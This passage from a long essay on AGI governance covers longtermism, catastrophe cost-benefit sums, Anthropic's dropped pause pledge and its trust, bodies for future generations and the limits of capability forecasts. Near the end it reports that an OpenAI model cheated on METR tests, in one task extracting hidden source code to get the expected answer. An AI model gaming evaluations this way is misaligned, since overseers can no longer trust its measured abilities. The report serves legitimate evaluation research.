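2. Choices about AGI may be irreversible.
3. Present institutions undercount such effects.
4. So institutions should be changed.

Few people reject the first premise outright, but people disagree about what it includes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calculates that counting lives over the next billion years makes the destruction of the Earth ten million times worse, and then asks who would be harmed by the loss of those lives. If people who are never born lose nothing, extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it. A permanent dictatorship, by contrast, would have victims in every generation.

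Even then, there is the non-identity problem. A major decision about AGI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. Somebody living under the dictatorship in 2200 would probably never have existed if we had chosen better, so it is hard to say that our choice made her worse off. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses this problem to question the step from "this would be better for the far future" to "we ought to do it". He also denies that moral limits on our actions, and our freedom to pursue our own lives, become insignificant whenever the stakes are high.

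These doubts count more against strong longtermism than against long-term orientation. A child born this year could be alive in 2110, so many of the people who will be affected over the next century are already alive.

To support the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill describe "persistent states", conditions that tend to last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is an authoritarian state that is first to build AI far more capable than people, uses AI police and soldiers to prevent any revolt, and then hands power to an AI system that never ages. Schmidt and Barrett point out that far weaker institutions, such as the US Constitution, already shape events for centuries.

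Whether AGI could cause either outcome is in dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the leading arguments for an AI catastrophe also weaken the case for longtermism, since many longtermists regard AI as this century's main existential risk. But the premise is only that the choices *may* be irreversible. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the chance of irreversibility is negligible, which is much harder than showing that the arguments are inconclusive.

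The third premise has a good deal of support. Future people can't vote, lobby or buy anything. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) lists uncertainty, bias, election incentives and time inconsistency. Time inconsistency means that a government makes the best plan and later wants to abandon it. The law professor Alberto Alemanno, in the Cambridge Core blog's *Long-term Risks and Future Generations* (2024), adds that special interests have too much influence on policy and that global cooperation is weak.

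Nuclear waste and, to some extent, climate change are exceptions. Neglect of the future is also hard to distinguish from neglect of rare disasters in general. Governments that don't prepare for a pandemic are failing people who are alive now. If neglect of rare disasters is the main fault, giving future generations a representative may not correct it.

The conclusion follows only if a reform would also work, do more good than harm and leave voters with enough control. Schmidt and Barrett think the case for changing institutions may be stronger than the case for asking individuals to make sacrifices, since governments have far more power and the institutions they set up tend to last. But a harmful institution can last just as long, so the value of keeping options open is a reason to prefer reforms that a later parliament can undo.

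### What present people would pay to avoid catastrophe

Governments can justify preventing catastrophes without settling what we owe to future generations. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for road safety. It defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics, it puts the risk over the next hundred years at 17% or more. Each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade would be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

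Their ten-year programme includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure | $1.27 trillion |
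| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value for Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |

The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations and the rest of the world count for nothing. These assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a discount rate of 3%, a value of $11.8 million per life and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

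The 0.1-point reduction has the least support of any figure, and they defend it only as "a low bar". On the cautious assumptions, a reduction of 0.05 points would bring benefits of $323 billion, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. The case for the AI part is stronger because that part accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. An estimate of the AI risk could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing that conclusion, as long as the research does some good.

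Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on strong longtermism, because it "overshoots". It could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk, because the best measures pass it and each later measure reduces risk by less. If two measures each halve a 1% risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. Governments could still fund some projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges, to the extent that citizens want them. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, that would come to $1.65 billion annually.

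Other calculations support far larger sums. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an imaginary planner who wants the best for society would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk of doom from AI. For the United States, that is about fifty times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. However, this figure is the value of removing the risk entirely, which nobody can currently offer. A government would still need to know how much risk each dollar removes.

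### Can anyone know the distant effects?

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. Hastening the scientific revolution was probably the most useful thing they could have done, but they could not have thought of it, and might have spread Christianity by force instead. People today may be missing something just as important.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that decision-makers can only use what they know, and can include a category for possibilities they haven't thought of. They also argue that the unpredictable effects of everyday choices plausibly cancel out, whereas AI safety research is at least more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. A society that is too uncertain to act can pay for research or save its money until it knows more.

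The reply is convincing for extinction. We can know that an extinct species won't recover without knowing what people in the year 3000 will value, so we only need to predict effects over the next few years. The reply is less convincing for measures meant to shape distant societies, because today's reformers may have the wrong values too. Even near-term effects can be hard to predict. A strict law in one country might reduce the risk, or might move development to a country with weaker rules.

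### The people already being harmed

Concern for distant catastrophes can draw attention away from poverty, disease and the harm that AI already does. *Against longtermism* objects that strong longtermism treats short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, the harm done by a program that unfairly rejects job applicants counts for almost nothing in comparison.

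Shulman and Thornley's approach avoids the worst of this because it counts present deaths first and gives the distant future no special claim on the budget. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* reaches a similar position on moral grounds. It divides value between the near and the long term, so a project for the far future could no longer win simply because its possible benefits are enormous.

Work on current harms and work on catastrophic risks still compete to some extent. The EU's unit for evaluating models is small, so time spent on biological weapons leaves less for chatbots that encourage suicide. Some work, such as incident reporting and outside access to models, serves both purposes. For the rest, a regulator could set aside separate budgets so that staff don't have to weigh every current complaint against a possible global catastrophe.

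### What delay costs

Caution can also cause deaths by postponing cures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that faster science stops being worthwhile only if the dangers it brings raise mortality by more than 0.12%. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk implied an increase of 0.002% to 0.04%, so the expected benefits of science were three to sixty times the expected harm. But this comparison covers science as a whole, and the forecasters included specialists in biology, so it can't show that AGI is worth the risk.

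About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. That is about the expected number of deaths from a 1 in 13,000 chance that all 8 billion people die. By this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile for people alive now if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 13,000. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 270.

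Future people have less reason to hurry AGI development than people alive today. If humanity could last another million years, a year's delay would lose future people about a millionth of the benefits, so they would gain from it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Nick Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The disagreement about speed is therefore partly a conflict of interest between generations, and old or seriously ill people may reasonably want faster development than their grandchildren would.

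These figures apply to a delay that makes AGI safer. A pause in which nobody does any safety research has the same drawbacks and little benefit. A permanent ban differs from both because it could deprive every later generation of whatever AGI might have given them.

### If AGI is near, the problem is haste

At a discount rate of 3%, a harm five years away counts for only about 14% less than the same harm today. If AGI arrives that soon, even people who care only about the next decade have ample reason to avoid a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after OpenAI restarted its tests, so a one-week planning horizon would have been long enough to include it.

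Shulman and Thornley blame competition, which pushes companies and countries to cut corners. They add that whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go first. Suppose five equally well-informed developers put the risk of launching a system at 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 20%, and each will launch if its own estimate is below 2%. The developer with the 1% estimate launches, although the average estimate is 7.4%. Telling that developer to care more about the year 2100 wouldn't help, because it sincerely believes the risk is small, but requiring it to consult the others' estimates might help.

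A developer that cares about the distant future may even hurry more if it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise win. So if AGI is close, giving more weight to later effects is the less useful part of long-term orientation. The other part, keeping to a decision when it becomes inconvenient, matters within months. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause.

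## What long-term orientation requires of institutions

Keeping to a decision is hard because of time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. At first, the government's best policy is to announce that it will never protect houses built there, so that nobody builds any. But once the houses are there, the best policy is to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so the announcement doesn't stop them.

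A promise to stop developing AI has an extra weakness, because the models dangerous enough to trigger it are also likely to be the most profitable. Suppose a developer promises to delay any dangerous model by six months, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. A delay would cost $100 million in lost sales in the first year, and the cost would triple every year. The developer would keep its promise for three years, while a delay costs at most $900 million, and break it in the fourth, when a delay costs $2.7 billion. If no model is dangerous before the fourth year, the developer will break its promise the first time it applies, despite never having broken it before.

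Changing a plan is consistent over time if the change responds to new information that would have altered the original plan had it been known at the start, as when a doctor stops a treatment because of a new test result. Changes to Anthropic's plans can be judged by the same criterion.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of safeguards to levels of capability, though it left the higher levels largely undefined. If capabilities outran the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy also had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. From the second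 version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes most of the measures it considers necessary to keep catastrophic risk low at higher capabilities. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals alongside its risk reports.

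Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
- **Politics.** Governments have moved towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety has been slow.
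- **Cost.** One company may be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND calls its strictest level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down without help from regulators.

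Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He also doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy, and preferred to say so early rather than abandon the pledge to pause at the last moment.

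In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, and recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said that people had based career decisions on the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of this. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that going back on a promise has bad consequences for a company, even if the promise was never a firm commitment and the reasons are strong.

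Anthropic did learn after 2023 that the tests were ambiguous. But it had already anticipated competition, since the first version included an escape clause for reckless rivals, and Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The pledge was also closer to constraining the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote in its log of policy changes (2026) that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

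So the change looks like a mixture of learning and time inconsistency. Smaller revisions are similarly ambiguous. In 2024, after finishing some tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month its stricter security standard first took effect, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave sensible reasons both times, but a company that writes its own rules can usually find sensible reasons to change them.

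Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, and the delay then lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it still has that lead. The second is when every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. The promise doesn't cover a close race against careless rivals, when a pledge to pause would be hardest to keep.

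### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission from financial pressure. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and its single special share lets it elect a majority of the directors. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters.

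As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors it elects. Its majority may be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the seventh director, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

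OpenAI's history shows why employees matter. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Anthropic's arrangement mainly protects its leaders from shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. But Anthropic had no public shareholders when it dropped the pledge. It blamed competitors, and a trust can't make competitors slow down. The board also only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

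The trust has narrower powers. It can demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Requiring approval is a useful check because that argument is a tempting excuse for going ahead. But stopping would be far more expensive now than in 2023. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash.

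### Bodies for future generations

If companies can't bind themselves, somebody outside has to hold them to their decisions. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies". The Anthropic case suggests what an outside institution would need:

- a mandate that covers harm decades away
- protection from people who want quick results
- money that nobody can cut off in a bad year
- staff and records that outlast any one model or minister
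- the power to delay or stop a project
- a duty to revise its rules, with someone else's consent before it loosens them

Several countries have set up bodies with the first of these.

| Body | Powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Members of parliament respond to the government's report on the future and rarely handle bills | Permanent since 2000 |
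| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | Could demand information, examine bills and ask for time to comment | Parliament appointed no successor after 2006 and later abolished it |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations, from 2008 | Could investigate and challenge decisions that harmed the environment | Merged into the general ombudsman's office in 2012, with weaker powers |
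| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016 | Advises and reviews public bodies, which must take reasonable steps to follow recommendations | Still operating |

Of the four bodies, the two that could most easily obstruct a government were the only ones to lose their independence. This suggests that such a body survives more easily if it has no power to stop government action, though four cases are too few to prove a rule.

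The Welsh law has the clearest mandate, requiring public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It may have influenced the 2019 decision not to build a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed, but nobody can say how much. Supporters often credit the law, but the First Minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, and a planning inspector who had heard the arguments based on the law still recommended building the road. In the same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the law against a school closure because its duties were too general for a court to enforce in that way.

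Advocates of institutions for future generations tend to judge success by activity. *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John, presents a British parliamentary group for future generations as a success because it attracted 75 members, launched an inquiry and supported a bill. That is impressive for a group with about one full-time employee, but it doesn't show that any long-term risk fell. On the Cambridge Core blog, Alemanno describes such initiatives as still marginal. Measuring their effect would be hard in any case, because we can't observe, for example, how Wales would have fared without its future generations law.

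John and MacAskill go further, proposing official research bodies and archivists, assessments of how laws affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber for future generations. The chamber would be the most powerful of these if it could block laws, but it would probably provoke opposition, as Israel's commission did.

### Independence, money and memory

Central banks show that insulation from short-term pressure can work. A government facing an election may want low interest rates even though the resulting inflation comes later. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. The comparison doesn't prove that independence caused the lower inflation. Adam Posen argued in the same year that countries with powerful financial sectors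 opposed to inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation.

Sudden changes in central bank independence are better evidence. When the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the long-run inflation implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point, before the Bank had much of a record. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and annual inflation reached 85% in October 2022, though energy prices also contributed.

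An AI regulator would have a harder job than a central bank. A central bank has a numerical target, and everyone can see within a year or two whether the bank is missing it. If an AI regulator prevents a catastrophe, nothing visible happens, and critics can say that nothing would have happened anyway.

Setting money aside for a long-term task doesn't ensure that it will be available when needed, as nuclear waste disposal shows. From 1983 to 2014, American electricity customers paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power into a fund for waste disposal. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but Congress has to approve the spending, and it stopped paying for the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government has since paid power companies more than $10 billion in compensation for failing to take their waste. Sweden's reactor owners also pay into a fund, but the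 company responsible for disposal can draw on it for approved work, and it began building a repository in 2025. Funding wasn't the only difference. The Swedish municipality had agreed to host the site, whereas Congress overrode Nevada's objection.

Institutions can easily lose technical knowledge. In the 2000s the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads needed more of a secret material known as Fogbank, but no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the staff with the expertise had left. Government auditors reported a year's delay and about $69 million in extra costs. AI developers replace their models much more often than governments replace warheads. An investigator who wants to know when a dangerous behavior first appeared would need the old models, the training records and somebody who understands them. One of Anthropic's roadmap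 goals is a central record of its critical development work, but the record would still belong to Anthropic.

### The power to stop, and the duty to revise

In 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide. The law then allowed it to start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, repeatedly restarted the 60-day period by finding the application incomplete, although the company contacted her or her superiors about fifty times. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. There were about 10,000 cases worldwide and 17 known cases in the United States, where the company had given out samples. This is unusually clear evidence that the power to delay can prevent harm. Kelsey only had to show that the evidence of safety was inadequate, not that the drug was dangerous.

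Nuclear waste rules cover longer periods than any other safety rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first radiation limits for Yucca Mountain covered 10,000 years. In 2004 a court rejected that cut-off because scientists had advised that the highest doses might come later. The agency then extended the standard to a million years. An outside challenge made that rule stricter, whereas Anthropic could loosen its own rules. It says it will try not to weaken its roadmap goals merely because it can't meet them, but nobody outside the company can hold it to that.

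Planning for the distant future doesn't guarantee competence in the present. America's repository for military plutonium waste, in New Mexico, has to contain the waste for 10,000 years, and regulators check every five years that it still meets the standard. In 2014, fifteen years after it opened, a drum burst because workers at another site had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The repository stopped taking waste for about three years.

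### Who pays for harm that comes late

A nuclear operator earns money for decades and then has to dismantle the plant. If it has already spent the money by then, taxpayers pay for the work. Britain now expects to spend over £100 billion cleaning up its old nuclear sites, mostly from public funds. In the 1990s electricity customers paid a levy that ministers had linked to decommissioning, but much of it went towards building the Sizewell B reactor. To prevent such shortfalls, American regulators require private operators to keep decommissioning money in separate trusts.

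Even a protected fund depends on its investments. Suppose dismantling a plant will cost £1 billion in 60 years. If the fund grows by 2% a year after inflation, the operator has to set aside

£1 billion ÷ 1.02^60 ≈ £305 million.

If growth is 1%, the fund will be about £446 million short. This method suits a bill that is certain to arrive and that engineers can estimate, but a catastrophe caused by AI might never happen, and nobody can estimate its cost well.

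In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for nuclear accidents. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. Because operators share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety, and a similar pool might do the same for AI developers.

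But $16 billion is small compared with the cost of a major disaster. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion. The plant's operator had unlimited legal liability but couldn't pay, so the state lent it money and took control of it.

Liability also gives weak incentives when the damage could exceed a company's assets. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion but the firm's expected loss by only $50 million, so the firm won't buy it unless it is required to.

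Larger firms have this problem too. At $7 million per life, a company worth $1.5 trillion could compensate for about 214,000 deaths if it kept its value, but it would lose value after causing them. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) therefore proposes that when a developer causes a smaller harm, courts should add damages for the uninsurable catastrophe it risked, so that the developer pays while it still can. However, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and the available methods can't do that reliably.

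### Control, capture and speed

An institution that can resist ministers can also resist voters. Elected politicians usually set a central bank's aim or legal mandate, and the bank chooses the interest rate. An AI regulator could work the same way, with parliament deciding how much risk is acceptable and the regulator deciding whether a particular model meets the limit. The Israeli and Hungarian cases also show that parliaments can take back what they have delegated, perhaps too easily. Requiring two votes to abolish an institution, one before and one after an election, would leave voters in control but prevent parliament from abolishing it hastily.

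Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a more serious danger. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima found that this had happened to the nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it with a separate body in 2012. In 2024 the new regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault underneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. Separation seems to help, but much of the expertise in AI is inside the companies, so a regulator would also have to pay well and limit how soon its staff could join a developer.

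Some long-term institutions do act slowly. Nuclear-waste agencies, for example, take decades to choose a site. But in March 2020 the US Federal Reserve could cut interest rates twice in two weeks, at unscheduled meetings, because it already had the authority, staff and data. An AI regulator would need all three in place before an emergency.

Anthropic's procedures are slow by that standard. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. It asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within another 30 days. A regulator that relied on such reports would have learned of the danger to Hugging Face weeks after the break-in. To act in time, the regulator would need to receive the developer's alerts in real time and have someone on duty with the authority to stop the test.

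## Deep uncertainty and the limits of probability

A regulator with the power to stop a test still has to decide when to use that power. For a nuclear reactor, it can compare an estimated accident rate with a limit. Many estimates of AGI risk exist too, but people who have studied the question for months give figures that differ by a factor of 100 or more. Policy researchers call this kind of situation deep uncertainty.

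### What makes uncertainty deep

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed the usual definition of deep uncertainty at RAND in 2003. Uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities of the main unknowns, or how good or bad the outcomes would be.

With ordinary risk, how the world works, how likely each outcome is, and what matters are all settled. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a fairly constant share of them do, so the loss is an ordinary business expense. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record, because the decision is nearly unique. The manufacturer faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, but lacks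 only the probabilities and has nobody else to convince. Deep uncertainty can also include disputes between parties about how the world works and what matters.

Ignorance is different because people cannot assign a probability to an outcome they haven't thought of. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants around 1930 could not have estimated the chance that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

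Ordinary disagreements are often easy to resolve. For example, two people who disagree about whether a coin is biased can toss it a thousand times. A disagreement is deep if no test that both sides accept would settle it before the decision is due. The 2003 definition is weak here because anyone who profits from delay can refuse to agree, as tobacco companies did for decades about lung cancer. A disagreement should therefore count as deep only if each side has reasons that survive examination.

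*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when uncertainty is deep, because experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised.

### A die, a drug, the sea and AGI

A fair die is a case of ordinary risk. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with three hidden faces. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank, so a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. Lohn calls the lower bound "Belief" and the upper bound "Plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance. Anyone who could roll the die enough times could close the gap.

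A new drug is like a die with hidden faces that trials gradually reveal. Developers have a base rate even before trials begin, since roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Even so, some ignorance remains. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, where few people had thought to look for side effects.

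In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because of "deep uncertainty" about ice sheets. Scientists disagree, for example, about whether tall ice cliffs in Antarctica will collapse under their own weight.

| Case | Agreed model? | Agreed probabilities? | Agreed values? | Outcomes known? |
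|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Die with hidden faces | Yes | No, until someone rolls it often | Yes | Yes: star or no star |
| New drug | Mostly | Increasingly, as trials report | Mostly | Mostly |
| Sea level in 2100 | Not for ice sheets | Only for part of the range | No: people discount the future differently | Mostly |
| AGI | No | No | No | No |

AGI is the only case with a "no" in every column. The disagreement about values is over how much weight to give future people and the harm caused by delay. The other three entries need more evidence.

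### No accepted reference class

Most risk estimates start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. A car insurer, for example, uses accidents among similar drivers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that human extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these involved losing control of a machine more capable than its makers.

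An estimate of the risk from AGI depends largely on the choice of reference class. The record is reassuring if AGI is compared with earlier technologies, none of which has yet wiped out humanity, but alarming if it is compared with the arrival of a more capable species. No past observation shows which comparison is right.

Jackson and colleagues note that experts also dispute how to model an AI catastrophe, contesting both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main quantities in them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen add in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the FrontierMath problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved 2%. Policymakers may therefore not understand what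 a system can do until it is too late to intervene.

### Abilities that change faster than anyone can measure them

Even the abilities of present models are hard to measure. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating.

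| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is sensible but relies on the trend continuing.

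Besides cheating, a shortage of long tasks makes AI performance hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

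The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph's tasks are unrealistic, since a computer can score all of them and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the sample of people used to set the human completion times is too small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the charts exaggerate how close AGI is.

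METR has tried to fix some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. A model can therefore improve exponentially at work that a computer can check while remaining poor at work that only people can judge. Nobody knows how much of each ability an AGI would need.

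Access inside a company resolves less uncertainty than one might expect. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess for the overall speed-up was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has promised specific precautions once AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. That threshold falls within METR's range, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible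 interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found informative, so outsiders can't check METR's judgement.

### Forecasts decades apart

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 that shows how much the wording matters. Some respondents were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks.

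Narrower definitions of AGI produce earlier forecasts. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition, which requires a system to match people in most economically useful cognitive work. They find 2030 to 2040 a plausible window and an earlier date possible.

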